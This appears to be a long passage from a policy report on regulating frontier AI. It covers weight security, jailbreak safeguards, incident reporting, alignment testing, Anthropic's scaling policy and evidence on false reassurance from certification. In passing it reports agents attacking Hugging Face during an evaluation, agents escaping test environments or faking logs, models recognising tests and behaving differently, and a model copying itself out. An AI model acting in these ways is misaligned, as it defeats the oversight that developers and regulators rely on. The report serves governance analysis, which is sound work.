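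A harder problem is ARI's proposal that development or deployment should stop while people dispute whether a protection is adequate. Experts dispute the adequacy of nearly every protection against misalignment, so a regulator that applied the rule literally would halt most frontier work. Otherwise, it would have to decide which disputes count. The proposal needs a standard of evidence for that decision, such as a finding by the examiners that a specific failure remains possible.

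Developers' frameworks already cover the right topics. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written for specific regulatory obligations, covers loss of control as well as cyberattacks, manipulation and weapons. But without a measure of alignment, the misalignment section of a framework would probably become a long description of tests and teams. ARI proposes to address this with an adequacy check and a rule that passing an examination never gives a developer immunity from lawsuits, so that developers still have a reason to fix dangers their examiners missed.

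### Research and access

The other requirements rely on existing evidence. A duty to fund research could produce better evidence, including the missing test of alignment, much as General Motors helped produce a workable crash-test dummy after the Chrysler ruling.

A law could require large developers to spend 1% of annual revenue on measuring alignment. For the smallest company in the top tier of the state laws, that would be $5 million a year. A developer could comply on paper by relabelling projects it would have paid for anyway, because work that makes a model follow instructions better is useful for both safety and sales. Pooling the money in a fund run by a public body would reduce that problem and stop the regulated companies from choosing which tests get built. Defenders of the requirement can point out that a developer has little commercial reason to pay for a test that might block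 its own product, so without a legal duty the work may get too little money.

Research funding won't help much if researchers can't study the models. The outside assessments that OpenAI announced in November give some idea of what companies will offer voluntarily. According to Mowshowitz, METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a narrower job than the broad survey METR had proposed. Transluce has six weeks to examine the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests and can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Goodfire will study models' internal workings, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. The assessors can't read the company's Slack messages, and none of them is assigned to check whether OpenAI keeps its safety commitments.

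Transluce's work is still useful because it bears directly on whether alignment tests are any good. But a company that grants access can also limit that access. Mikita Balesni, a former OpenAI safety researcher, recalled outside auditors negotiating with the company over small improvements in access even though Altman had already promised them access like an employee's.

OpenAI dismissed Balesni and two colleagues, Jasmine Wang and Tomek Korbak, around the start of October. According to Mediafax's *Cercetători concediați de OpenAI denunță riscurile legate de inteligența artificială*, OpenAI accuses them of sharing sensitive information without following proper procedures, including with an outside review group. The researchers say they acted within their duties, and OpenAI says it doesn't fire people for raising concerns. Whoever is right, employees at any developer may now hesitate to talk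 to an assessor.

A law requiring developers to give assessors access could remove much of this uncertainty. It would need to specify which records assessors may read, which staff they may interview in private, how long they may stay and what the company may delete from their reports, and to protect employees who answer their questions. A developer could comply grudgingly, by handing over millions of unsorted transcripts or sending a lawyer to every interview, so the regulator would need the power to settle access disputes quickly. The law would be useful because more than one team could examine the same evidence, which would also show how often competent teams disagree, but it would not establish whether a model is aligned.

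### Judging developers by what happens in use

Ion Stoica, a computer scientist at Berkeley, thinks regulators put too much weight on what happens before release. In *We don't imprison humans preemptively based on the capability to commit crime* (2026), he argues that nobody can anticipate every task, tool and setting an AI system will meet, and that a certificate can't cover a tool that didn't exist when the regulator issued it. He wants pre-release testing to be a baseline and most oversight to come from an "AI Safety Management System", a continuous, independent assessment of how a system behaves in the real world. Developers would have heavier duties as their systems became more autonomous and widely used, and would get some legal protection for monitoring honestly, disclosing incidents and fixing them fast. Stoica co-founded Databricks, Anyscale and Arena, which ranks AI models, so he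 has a commercial interest in how governments regulate and evaluate AI.

For alignment, his argument is stronger than he makes it. He doesn't mention that models recognise tests, which gives regulators a further reason to prefer evidence from real use. A regulator that monitored a developer's safety management could also measure how long staff take to answer an alert, how many agent sessions nobody reviews, or how often the same failure returns after a fix. A developer can write plenty of procedures before release, but two years of response times are harder to fake if the logs are tamper-proof.

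The comparison with criminal law works less well. Courts can punish a person after a crime, and most crimes do limited damage. A model can't be punished in any ordinary sense, and fining its developer does little good if the harm is irreversible. Societies also set requirements in advance for dangerous activities, and Stoica accepts baseline qualifications for drivers and doctors.

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal evaluation, so a rule that applied only after release would have missed much of what happened. ARI's proposal covers a company's internal use of its models and would allow emergency orders against development itself. Stoica's approach would need the same scope, with assessment starting when training starts.

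David Robinson, who wrote the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches before he resigned, gives another reason to look at companies' day-to-day behavior. According to The News, he criticizes a culture of rushing from launch to launch and wants AI companies to run more like nuclear plants and busy airports, where backup systems keep one person's mistake from becoming a disaster. He doubts that regulation alone will bring this about, and he may be right, since a law can't order a company to be careful. But an inspector who arrives unannounced, triggers an alert and finds nobody watching has learned something about the culture that probably isn't in the company's published framework.

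## Whether starting with the ready goals builds capacity for the rest

The best argument for starting with weight security, safeguards and incident reporting is that mandates for them would create inspectors with the technical training, budget and legal power to enter unannounced and trigger an alert. A regulator could later send these inspectors to examine alignment. The argument combines several claims about how this capacity would build up, and some are much stronger than others.

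In *Standards, Incentives, and Evidence*, Brundage argues that governing frontier AI takes standards that define what counts as "safe and secure enough", incentives for developers to follow them, and evidence that they do. Checking each goal against these three requirements helps show what it lacks. Brundage would like Congress to fine developers that break the standards, but he accepts that government purchasing rules, insurers or investors could supply the incentive instead. He notes that the three requirements leave things out, including the technical solutions themselves.

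A mandate supplies an incentive, which is most of what SL3 weight security lacks, since usable standards and testers already exist. Alignment has no agreed standard or dependable evidence, so regulators would have no basis for a fine. Mandates for the ready goals would therefore help with alignment only if they also produced some of the missing standards or evidence.

### How much carries over to alignment

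Testing firms need customers, and mandates would provide them. Brundage calls such sources of business "demand signals" and wants several independent ones. Reviewers who can assess alignment are especially scarce. Karnofsky, who led the 2026 rewrite of Anthropic's safety policy, explains in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company promised outside review only for far more capable models, partly because it was still working out who could do it impartially. Impartiality is hard to ensure because many Anthropic employees have friends in AI safety non-profits and could become major donors to them. Karnofsky hopes that promising review, even far in advance, will show potential reviewers that work is coming.

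Funding security audits wouldn't do much about that shortage. Auditors who check server access learn to read logs, protect secrets and resist pressure from clients, but not to tell whether a model behaves well only because it has recognised a test. People who test safeguards would be more useful, since they already attack models and read the results. But they usually know when a jailbreak has worked, whereas an alignment tester who finds no problem can't tell whether the test missed one.

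A more promising claim is that testing gets cheaper with use. Steinhardt's *Building Technology to Drive AI Governance* argues that better measurement and lower costs have repeatedly made regulation possible. His examples include the chassis dynamometer, which simulates road resistance and gave US regulators the repeatable readings they needed for fuel-economy standards. The newsletter Import AI, whose writer built measurement teams at Anthropic, agrees with the general argument. Steinhardt says AI evaluation is now very expensive, with METR often spending months of staff time on one set of tests. He expects the cost to follow Wright's law, under which the cost of making something falls by a fixed percentage each time total output doubles.

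If that percentage is 20% and the first investigation costs $400,000, the value of the computing credits METR used at OpenAI, the tenth would cost about $190,000 and the hundredth about $91,000. Five developers releasing six models a year each would need more than three years to reach the hundredth. Because few companies build frontier models, a mandate would lower costs more slowly than Steinhardt's comparison with solar panels suggests. Much of the saving should still carry over to alignment, because the expensive part is reading long records of what agents did. Software that searches those records for a successful jailbreak could also search them for deception.

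Steinhardt's history supports funding alignment measurement directly, a slightly different policy from starting with the ready goals. Regulators had the dynamometer before they could write the fuel-economy standard. This doesn't show that a rule on weight security would produce ways to measure alignment. The crash-test dummy is a better precedent for a rule that speeds up measurement, but that rule sped up the development of its own test, not a test for a different goal.

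*Escaping AI's Measurement Trap*, in Issues in Science and Technology, argues that the tests for AI models come from the same companies and competitive pressures as the models, and that models learn to perform for the tests. A gas pipe, by contrast, doesn't leak less because a satellite is overhead. Cheaper tests could make the problem worse if developers used them more often in training.

Mandates could also build expertise in government. *Position* (2024), a paper on the technical basis of AI regulation, argues for closer ties between AI researchers and regulators and for more technical expertise inside governing institutions. This expertise does seem to carry over from the ready goals to the others. Britain's AISI runs both jailbreak tests and the sabotage experiments described earlier. A regulator that had run a few dozen attack exercises would already have secure computers, contracts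 and lawyers who understood the subject. But AISI built its teams with public money and no power to compel anyone, so a legislature that only wanted expert staff could fund them without a mandate.

A mandate adds compulsory data, and incident reporting is the most useful of the ready goals for collecting it. Reports of agents escaping a test environment or faking their logs are direct evidence about alignment. Over several years, a regulator could use these reports to compare test results with behaviour in real use, as Hsu and Arnesen attempted, after adjusting for differences in how well developers detect incidents.

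Weight security helps with the other goals in another way. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) points out that a thief can run stolen weights without the developer's safeguards. The thief could also retrain a well-behaved model to behave badly. A cap on outgoing data would slow both a spy who had broken in and a model that tried to copy itself out.

These protections limit the damage a misaligned model could do, but they don't show whether a model is misaligned. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) treats these two issues separately. Its argument that severe hidden misalignment is unlikely relies on experience with earlier models, how Anthropic trained the current ones, and alignment tests. It groups weight security with sandboxes and classifiers, as measures for blocking harm. In the safety case for a coding agent described earlier, better security would strengthen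 the step about containment but not the step about the agent's intentions.

### What Anthropic's own deadline produced

The closest thing to an experiment on these claims is a set of targets Anthropic imposed on itself. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, divided protections into AI Safety Levels (ASLs) and required any model that reached a specified capability to have the matching protections. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) calls this "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models that could cause a catastrophe without adequate safeguards. The policy worked somewhat like a technology-forcing deadline, though triggered by a capability instead of a date, because Anthropic hadn't yet built the protections for the next level, ASL-3.

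Anthropic's ASL-3 standard required safeguards that could withstand persistent attempts to misuse a model for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and strong protection of the model's weights against most thieves. Anthropic activated both in May 2025 for Claude Opus 4. It hadn't established that the model needed them, but it could no longer rule that out.

By then Anthropic had added more than 100 security controls. Employees who wanted access to the weights needed a physical key, a stated reason and a colleague's approval, and the access expired automatically. The company also began limiting how fast data could leave the systems that held the weights. According to its report *Activating ASL3 Protections*, building these limits forced it to understand how data moved out of its systems, which made intrusions easier to detect. To limit misuse, it trained classifiers to check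 users' requests and the model's answers, initially only for biological weapons, and it paid outsiders to report universal jailbreaks.

Anthropic described the extra computing that the classifiers needed as "moderate". At the time, 5.2% of its employees worked in security or related roles, just inside the 5 to 10% that the policy had anticipated. Anthropic (2026) later judged that it had met ASL-3 on its own and "at reasonable costs". That is encouraging for a mandate at about this level, but "moderate" and "reasonable" are too vague for a smaller developer to budget from.

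Karnofsky believes Anthropic wouldn't have made its models so resistant to jailbreaks without something like the policy. The work involved researchers, the engineers who run the product, staff who handle complaints about wrongly blocked requests, and the companies that offer Claude on their own platforms. Many of these people had other priorities, and a public goal gave them a reason to cooperate. He isn't sure the result was worth the effort. His account is one insider's view of one company, with no comparison group. OpenAI built comparable defences under its own framework, but Google DeepMind adopted a framework within months of Anthropic and still released a Gemini model that FAR.AI broke cheaply.

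The security target worked less well because people disagreed about what it meant. Karnofsky says some thought Anthropic was trying to stop even technically skilled employees with authorised access from stealing the weights. Others had a lower bar in mind, which he thinks the company would probably have met without its limits on outgoing data. The written standard moved towards the lower bar. Anthropic (2026) records in its policy's version history that a revision effective on May 14, 2025, the month it activated ASL-3, excluded all "sophisticated insiders". The company defines these as people who have, or can request, access to the systems that process the weights.

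A regulator would probably have resisted that change, or at least demanded a reason for it. Anthropic also decided for itself whether it had passed. It deliberately did not specify in its standard how long testers should attack the safeguards, how much access they should have or what would count as failure.

Karnofsky worries that concentrating on the weights also led the company to underinvest in the "unsexy" side of security, the many small improvements that protect against all kinds of attack. In November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company had found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. That fits Karnofsky's worry, but Amodei said the number was typical of what AI tools were finding across the industry.

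The ASL-3 work produced no test of alignment. Anthropic's main output on alignment at the time, a series of reports on the risk that its models would sabotage its work, came from a separate requirement. Its policy called for an "affirmative case" about misalignment once a model could do the work of an entry-level researcher. When Anthropic found it hard to confidently rule out that a model had reached that threshold, it promised sabotage reports for all future models clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5. It published the report for Opus 4.6 in February 2026.

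The habit of reporting did carry over to other goals. Anthropic learned where its defences were weakest by writing up how it met ASL-3, so it expanded the write-up into regular Risk Reports that also cover misalignment. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that METR questioned the methodology of a Risk Report but affirmed that the risk was low.

### What happened after the pledge went

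The levels above ASL-3 forced much less. Anthropic had left them mostly undefined, although staff generally understood them to require protection against state-backed thieves. In February 2026 its leaders thought models might well reach the relevant capabilities within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to build that protection in time without stopping development, possibly for years. He says staff could either try projects that would probably fail or improve security gradually and hope the requirement didn't take effect soon.

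The policy also put pressure on the company's own judgement. Declaring that a model had crossed the next threshold could have halted the company's business, so the company had a strong reason to find that the model hadn't. Karnofsky doesn't think Anthropic made unreasonable decisions, but he says he felt the pressure.

Version 3.0 of the policy, which took effect on February 24, 2026, removed the implied promise to pause. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research group GovAI, Williams and Freund stress that the company kept its ASL-3 protections. Anthropic moved the next security target, RAND's SL4, to a list of industry-wide recommendations, and it no longer promises an affirmative case on misalignment. The non-binding roadmap goals described earlier replaced the old targets.

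Anthropic said it eased its safety restrictions because its capability tests were too ambiguous to show clearly when a model had crossed a line, governments had little appetite for regulation, and it couldn't meet the higher requirements alone. An executive said unilateral commitments made little sense if competitors were "blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

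The change angered people who had taken the pledge literally. One commenter on the LessWrong copy of Karnofsky's post recalled Anthropic employees calling the policy an explicit commitment that outsiders should hold the company to. Williams and Freund also disliked the change at first, though they had never thought a pause likely. They came to prefer an honest policy to a promise the company wouldn't keep, but warned that other developers might use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies.

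Karnofsky concludes that a target forces progress when it is "ambitious but achievable". That is sensible advice for a company acting alone, but legislators should apply it with care. The higher levels were unachievable partly because only Anthropic would have paid for them. A law that bound every American developer would remove much of that disadvantage, although foreign rivals would remain. The experiment is therefore weak evidence against a legal requirement at SL4, and somewhat stronger evidence against requiring SL5, which RAND thought impossible in 2024 for technical reasons as well.

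Progress continued after the pledge ended. One of the new goals was to develop a method for attacking Anthropic's own safeguards that would outperform the hundreds of people in its bug bounty programme. Anthropic marked this goal complete on October 6, 2026, almost three months early. In late November, the company delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve weight security and alignment. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company also moved more than 100 additional employees to safety work.

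Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. HuffPost Greece's *Anthropic* (2026) reported that the delay may last longer if the company isn't satisfied with its progress by January, and that Anthropic's shares had risen 8%. So a company can slow down without having promised to, but Anthropic chose the length of the delay and can end it at any time. Amodei now wants legislation that would have government agencies or licensed testers examine frontier models and let regulators block them, which suggests that he doesn't think voluntary targets are enough either.

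### Rewards instead of mandates

Arbel (2026) argues in *Catalytic Regulation* that governments can build the same capacity with rewards. He proposes tax credits for safety research, a tax reduction for customers who use certified AI services, and priority in government contracts for developers that lead on safety. He would also create a presidential medal for perhaps three organisations a year and require the winners to publish some of their safety methods or tools. Arbel says that rewards face less opposition than mandates, and that the benchmarks and institutions they produce would make later mandates more effective.

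His political argument was stronger when he wrote it in April, before the Hugging Face attack, the FRONTIER Act and Amodei's call for binding rules. His historical evidence is mixed. Workplaces in a voluntary US safety programme have injury rates about 50% below their industry's average, but safe workplaces are more likely to volunteer. His best example is the Orphan Drug Act of 1983, which used tax credits to steer drug companies towards rare diseases. That law paid for the search for treatments, and regulators already knew how to judge whether a drug worked.

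Arbel's customer credit would depend on a similar judgement. He wants certification to cover robustness against attacks and resistance to deceptive alignment, in which a model only pretends to share its developers' aims. He concedes that comprehensive criteria may not exist yet, and suggests starting with common-sense requirements and updating them once or twice a year. That could work for robustness, but for deceptive alignment the regulator would need the same test that a mandate would require, which doesn't exist yet. Mistakes would do less harm under the credit, because a regulator relying on a bad test would waste a subsidy rather than fine a sound developer.

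The research credit avoids this problem because it rewards the search for a test without requiring anyone to pass one. Arbel acknowledges that safety research is hard to distinguish from work that makes models more capable. He thinks companies have little reason to devise elaborate schemes for a modest subsidy, and proposes audits to catch abuse. But the most likely abuse would be relabelling existing projects, which doesn't take an elaborate scheme.

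He also notes that OpenAI promised its safety team 20% of the computing power it had secured and gave it only 1 to 2%. He uses this to show that rich companies need help deciding where to spend, but it is equally good evidence that a promise without a penalty can mean very little. For weight security and safeguards, where a regulator can check the result, a mandate is the better tool because it binds companies that would ignore a medal. For alignment, a credit could usefully supplement compulsory research funding, especially at smaller developers that a levy would miss.

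### A phased mandate

A legislature could combine these ideas in a single law that sets deadlines for the ready goals and requires research on alignment. The dates and numbers below are illustrative and build on the sample mandates in earlier sections.

| From | Ready goals | Alignment |
|---|---|---|
| January 1, 2028 | Report weight thefts, escapes from control and autonomous attacks within 72 hours; detect 18 of 20 staged incidents a year; withstand a baseline of known jailbreaks | Large developers pay 1% of revenue into a public research fund and give outside assessors access to their records and staff |
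| January 1, 2029 | Reach SL3; withstand 100 hours of expert attack on biological safeguards, after a year of tests without penalties | The regulator starts annual trials of candidate alignment tests |
| January 1, 2031 | Meet the parts of SL5 that inspectors can measure, such as a cap on outgoing data | If no test has qualified, the regulator must explain why to the legislature and propose changes to the research programme |

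The 100-hour target can stay fixed after 2029 because attack tools keep improving, but the other requirements would need scheduled increases. One office should run the whole programme, since staff experience carries over only if the same people work on both columns. The fund should prioritise tools that both kinds of tester can use, such as software for searching agents' records. Fixed dates would also avoid the difficulty Anthropic had with ambiguous capability thresholds. The regulator would decide which developers the law covers, so no company would have to declare its own model dangerous.

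The law also needs a trigger for moving alignment into the first column. Lawfare, a legal publication, discusses a proposal for "automatability triggers", under which a rule would take effect only once cheap tools for complying with it exist. An alignment trigger could instead depend on a working test. Researchers would prepare 40 models, half of them trained to misbehave in ways the testers didn't know about, and two independent teams would apply the candidate test to all of them. Each team would have to identify at least 17 of the 20 models trained to misbehave and wrongly flag at most two of the others.

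If the teams' results were independent, a test that caught 95% of bad models would meet the first requirement with both teams about 97% of the time. A test that caught 70% would meet it about 1% of the time. But models with deliberately planted faults may be easier to catch than models whose faults arose by accident, so the test should also have to predict which models cause the most incidents in real use.

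Once a test met both conditions, the regulator would have a year to set a standard, and developers would have two more years to meet it. The regulator would repeat the trial whenever a new generation of models appeared, and suspend the standard if the test stopped working. Outsiders should be able to submit candidate tests, because developers might prefer that none qualified.

Some deadlines will prove too early, so the law needs a waiver. Anthropic's old policy is a poor model for one because the company that would benefit from the exception also decided whether it applied. Williams and Freund recount that the policy's first escape clause applied only in an "extreme emergency". A later version let the company lower its protections if a competitor reached, or was about to reach, the same threshold without equivalent protections.

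Under the phased mandate, only the regulator could grant a waiver. Each waiver would last at most a year, and the regulator would publish its reasons. A developer would have to show that it had tried to comply and that the necessary technology wasn't available. It would also pay roughly what compliance would have cost, so that waiting never saved money. A fee is better than an automatic shutdown because Karnofsky's experience suggests that very heavy consequences push people to declare that they have passed.

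Developers would probably also ask for waivers, arguing that a Chinese company was catching up. If the regulator accepted that argument, it should extend the deadline for every developer, because a waiver for only one would disadvantage competitors that had already paid to comply.

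## Whether meeting the ready targets gives false reassurance

Even if an alignment test qualified in the first year of trials, the phased mandate wouldn't hold developers to an alignment standard until about 2032. Until then, a developer could pass every compulsory test without anyone knowing how its models behaved when unobserved. Critics worry that people would take the passes as a sign that the models were safe.

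Suppose theft and misuse make up 60% of the danger from a model, and mandates halve that part, cutting the total danger by 30%. That gain would disappear if people felt safe enough to use the model 43% more, or if developers neglected the other dangers until they grew by three-quarters. Nobody knows the real shares, so the dispute is mostly about how much meeting the targets would change people's behaviour. Buyers and the public could assume that a compliant developer is a safe one. Developers could move money and staff to whatever the regulator scores, do no more than the target requires, or cite compliance as a defence in court. Legislators could consider the matter settled.

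### Reading "compliant" as "safe"

Website seals are the classic case of a certificate that meant less than it seemed to. In *Certifications and Site Trustworthiness*, Edelman checked more than 500,000 popular sites against SiteAdvisor, a service that rated how safe sites were. By SiteAdvisor's data, 5.4% of the sites with a seal from TRUSTe, the best-known issuer, were untrustworthy, compared with 2.5% of the rest. In *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications*, Edelman blames lax checking, which made the seal attractive to less trustworthy sites. The gap remained when he compared only complex commercial sites. He disclosed that he sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board.

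TRUSTe (2006) rejected the finding, saying that 12% of applicants failed on average and that every site it certified had to change something first. But a site can improve and still be worse than average. TRUSTe also described its standards as rules on consumer privacy. Such rules don't cover everything that makes a site safe to deal with, and a shopper could easily miss the difference.

A mandate would avoid part of this problem because it binds every developer above a threshold, so certificates wouldn't go only to the riskiest ones. Edelman's data show that a seal can be a bad guide, but he didn't measure what shoppers believed, so we can't tell how many of them it misled.

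Security certificates have a better record. Cyber Essentials is a British government scheme that certifies that organisations have basic protection against common cyberattacks. In the government's *Cyber Essentials 10 years on*, a minister said that certified organisations were 92% less likely to make an insurance claim. However, The Record, a cybersecurity news site, reported that only about 31,000 of more than 5 million eligible organisations held a certificate.

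With so few members, the scheme may mostly attract organisations that were already careful. Suppose one organisation in ten is careful and has a 0.1% chance of making a claim each year, while the others have a 1.4% chance. If the few certified organisations were all careful, they would claim about 92% less often than uncertified ones, even if certification had no effect.

CyberSmart's *Key takeaways from the Cyber Essentials impact evaluation report* (2024), a security vendor's summary, gives a fairer comparison. It cites a figure from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre that certified organisations made 80% fewer claims than organisations with the same insurance but no certificate. Differences in who buys insurance can't explain that gap, but careful organisations could still be more likely to certify. For the evaluation, the UK government commissioned a survey of 606 current and former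 certificate holders and 516 organisations that had never held one. Surveys like this are better at recording what managers think of a scheme than at counting the attacks it prevented.

The certificate probably does help against the common attacks it was designed to stop. But victims file insurance claims only for losses they notice, and a company might never notice a foreign agency copying its model's weights. Anyone who took an SL3 pass as protection against such an agency would be making the mistake critics fear, even if the pass was deserved.

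### Moving effort to whatever is scored

Hospitals provide the best evidence on whether compliance work improves security or replaces it. In *Health-Care Security Strategies for Data Protection and Regulatory Compliance* (2013), Kwon and Johnson studied 243 American hospitals using a statistical model that let security and compliance affect each other. In hospitals with mature security operations, breaches hurt compliance, but compliance didn't affect actual security. These hospitals may have spent their effort on paperwork, or they may have already exceeded the rules, so that complying changed little. The second explanation would also fit the leading AI developers if they are already close to SL3.

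Security Magazine's *Greater Hospital IT Security Doesn't Mean Fewer Cyberattacks* (2018) describes a study led by Corey Angst of Notre Dame in which hospitals using more security systems didn't have fewer breaches. A regulator that counted installed controls could therefore reward spending that didn't reduce breaches.

The best evidence on the other side comes from hospitals that joined health information exchanges, which are networks for sharing patient records. Temple University (2025) summarises a study in which joining cut the risk of a breach by 35%, mainly because members invested more in security. Strong governance of the exchange and state security laws increased the effect. The study compared changes over time in hospitals that did and didn't join, which deals with selection much better than the British insurance figures do. But joining an exchange isn't the same as passing a test,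 and members may have had other reasons to invest, such as partners who relied on them.

None of these studies measured the shift that matters most for AI, from risks with a test to risks without one. The closest evidence is Karnofsky's worry that Anthropic's focus on protecting weights came at the expense of general security, which is a shift within security. A research levy would offer some protection, but a developer already spending 3% of its revenue on alignment could treat a 1% levy as a reason to cut back.

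### When the floor becomes a ceiling

Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, use game theory to show how a minimum standard can make a product less safe. In their game, a regulator first sets a minimum safety level for a general-purpose developer, for a specialist that adapts the developer's base model to a particular use such as medical screening, or for both. The two companies then agree how to split the revenue, and the developer invests before the specialist does.

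In the simplest version, safety is one number, and revenue rises in proportion to the safety of the final product. Each company's costs rise with the square of the safety it adds. If b₀ is the safety of the base model, b₁ the safety of the final product and δ the developer's share of revenue, the profits are:

- developer: δb₁ − b₀²
- specialist: (1 − δ)b₁ − (b₁ − b₀)²

The table works through three cases with an even split of revenue.

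| Minimum safety level | Developer adds | Specialist adds | Final safety | Developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| 0.49 for the specialist only | 0 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| 0.5 for the developer, 1 for the specialist | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

In the second case, the developer knows that the specialist must reach 0.49 however little the developer invests, so it stops investing in safety and leaves all the safety work to the specialist. The specialist accepts because it makes a tiny profit. With these numbers, any specialist-only minimum between 0.375 and 0.5 lowers safety by up to a quarter. A minimum of 0.5 or more can't lower it, because the final product must then be at least as safe as it would have been without a rule.

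In the third case, both companies earn more and the product is twice as safe. They could have agreed to this without a regulator, but once the developer had invested, the specialist would have earned more by doing less than it promised. The rule makes the promise enforceable. Laufer and colleagues suggest that this could help explain why some companies ask for regulation.

They prove that weak specialist-only rules can backfire however the companies split revenue, unless one company takes all of it. They also find backfiring in simulations of 49,686 games in which the companies choose performance as well as safety.

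But the result depends on strong simplifications. The model assumes that everyone can measure safety exactly, that every company that stays in the market complies, and that buyers pay more for safer products. It has one general-purpose developer with no rivals, and nobody attacks the product. Harm to outsiders doesn't affect the companies' profits. Because everyone can measure safety exactly, nobody in the model can be falsely reassured, so it covers companies doing less but not people misreading a pass.

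Mandates for weight security and safeguards bind the developer directly, so they differ from the rule that backfires. The result is more a warning against regulating only the hospitals and banks that use AI. It also suggests that a minimum set slightly below current practice is the riskiest, because companies can cut back and still comply.

### How low the existing floor is

State laws that hold developers to their own frameworks may have set a low standard. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded twelve developers' frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. It scored each criterion from 0% to 100% and weighted the four groups of criteria equally. Most of the team worked at SaferAI, a non-profit focused on AI risk management.

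| Developer | Governance | Reducing risks | Identifying risks | Analysing risks | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 49% | 41% | 26% | 21% | 34% |
| OpenAI | 35% | 38% | 32% | 28% | 33% |
| G42 | 38% | 24% | 17% | 18% | 24% |
| Meta | 15% | 20% | 23% | 27% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 12% | 27% | 22% | 21% | 20% |
| Microsoft | 25% | 28% | 7% | 13% | 18% |
| Amazon | 21% | 23% | 11% | 16% | 18% |
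| xAI | 16% | 5% | 22% | 21% | 16% |
| NVIDIA | 23% | 14% | 14% | 11% | 16% |
| Magic | 10% | 8% | 12% | 14% | 11% |
| Naver | 18% | 8% | 7% | 7% | 10% |
| Cohere | 7% | 12% | 7% | 5% | 8% |
| Median | 20% | 21% | 16% | 17% | 18% |
| Best score on every criterion combined | 75% | 54% | 47% | 39% | 54% |

A developer could follow a typical framework perfectly and truthfully claim to comply with the law, even though the framework scored only 18%. More encouragingly, the bottom row shows that a company that copied the best of the twelve companies' provisions on each criterion would score 54%, three times the median. Legislators could require many of those provisions now without asking for anything new.

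The frameworks are weakest on the risks that are hardest to measure. No company committed to a process for finding new kinds of risk, and all scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept. On loss of control, companies mostly described research directions instead of protections. Cohere excluded autonomy and self-replication, partly because studies of those risks lacked mature methods. Leaving a risk out of a plan because it is hard to measure gives false reassurance.

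Vague wording also protects developers legally. A law that fines them for breaking their own promises gives them a reason to promise less, and a promise that uses phrases like "may consider" is hard to break. Some companies measure their risk against competitors' models, which could let the whole industry weaken its standards. xAI's draft framework included specific capability thresholds, but the final version didn't. Grok 4, which xAI had already released, exceeded the draft's cybersecurity thresholds.

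Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that these scores measure documents, not behaviour. A careful company with a short framework would score badly. They gave credit for describing a process without judging whether it was any good, and SaferAI had helped write the framework of G42, which came third. Rankings also depend on the method. Another assessor, AI Lab Watch, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. Anthropic has since replaced the version of its framework that Stelling and colleagues scored. The low scores overall are more credible than the ranking, because the criteria were deliberately demanding and no company came close to meeting them.

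### When legislators consider the matter settled

The best experiments on political reassurance concern voluntary environmental rules. Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018), in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, asked voters, environmental activists and government officials whether they supported strict laws, such as a ban on plastic food packaging, and asked again after describing what companies might do voluntarily. In these descriptions, either half or all of the industry took part, and companies used either 30% or 70% recycled plastic.

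Modest voluntary efforts reduced support for strict laws in all three groups. In simulations based on these results, reported in Malhotra (2019), supporters of regulation dominated in 68% of cases without any voluntary action, 16% when the whole industry made a shallow effort, and 4% when it made a serious one. Whether all companies joined mattered much more than how much they did. In their 2017 working paper, Malhotra, Monin and Tomz found the effect only when nearly every company took part, but in the published version they say it was strongest then.

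This should worry supporters of starting with the ready goals, because a mandate requires every large developer to take part. But the people in these experiments were reacting to imagined plastic packaging rules, and the political outcomes were simulated. A law also creates an agency whose staff can tell legislators what is still missing, which a voluntary scheme usually doesn't. Publicity about a new standard could draw attention to the problem and increase support for stricter rules.

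Recent AI laws provide evidence for both sides. CSIS thinks SB 53 locked later bills into its template. But Newsom ordered a review of California's rules within nine months of the law taking effect, after the Hugging Face attack. Legislators probably return to a subject when something goes visibly wrong, but hidden misalignment might cause no visible failure until it was too late.

### Critics who want less regulation, and critics who want more

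Some people who worry about false reassurance oppose most rules on AI models. Koonin (2026), in *Regulating AI Development*, accepts rules on how people use AI but doubts that governments can control its development. He thinks safety tests before release are unlikely to work, because the risks are too broad, people use models in too many ways and the technology changes too fast. Developers can move abroad, and outsiders can't easily tell a dangerous training run from ordinary computing. He says a scheme that claimed full control would produce "the illusion of safety without substance".

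His argument is strongest against claims of global control, which legislators shouldn't make for a national mandate. It is weaker against domestic standards for the few companies that build the most capable models, since CSIS could count only three models above 10²⁶ operations. An American developer can also have an accident at home whatever happens in China. Koonin himself wants to secure model weights, have developers keep detailed records for a government body, and have the government fund research into models' internal workings. He warns that even record-keeping rules can turn into "compliance theater", which measured results would help guard against. If legislators took only his advice to regulate use, and set weak rules, they would risk the backfiring that Laufer and colleagues describe.

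Rinehart (2025), in *Why New York's New AI Legislation Is Problematic*, criticised an early version of the RAISE Act for trying to ensure safety through the models themselves. He argued that the real danger of chemical, biological and nuclear weapons lies in access to materials, and that companies were already moving to filters and monitoring outside the model. He also asked why a developer that passed an audit should still have to meet a separate "reasonableness" standard.

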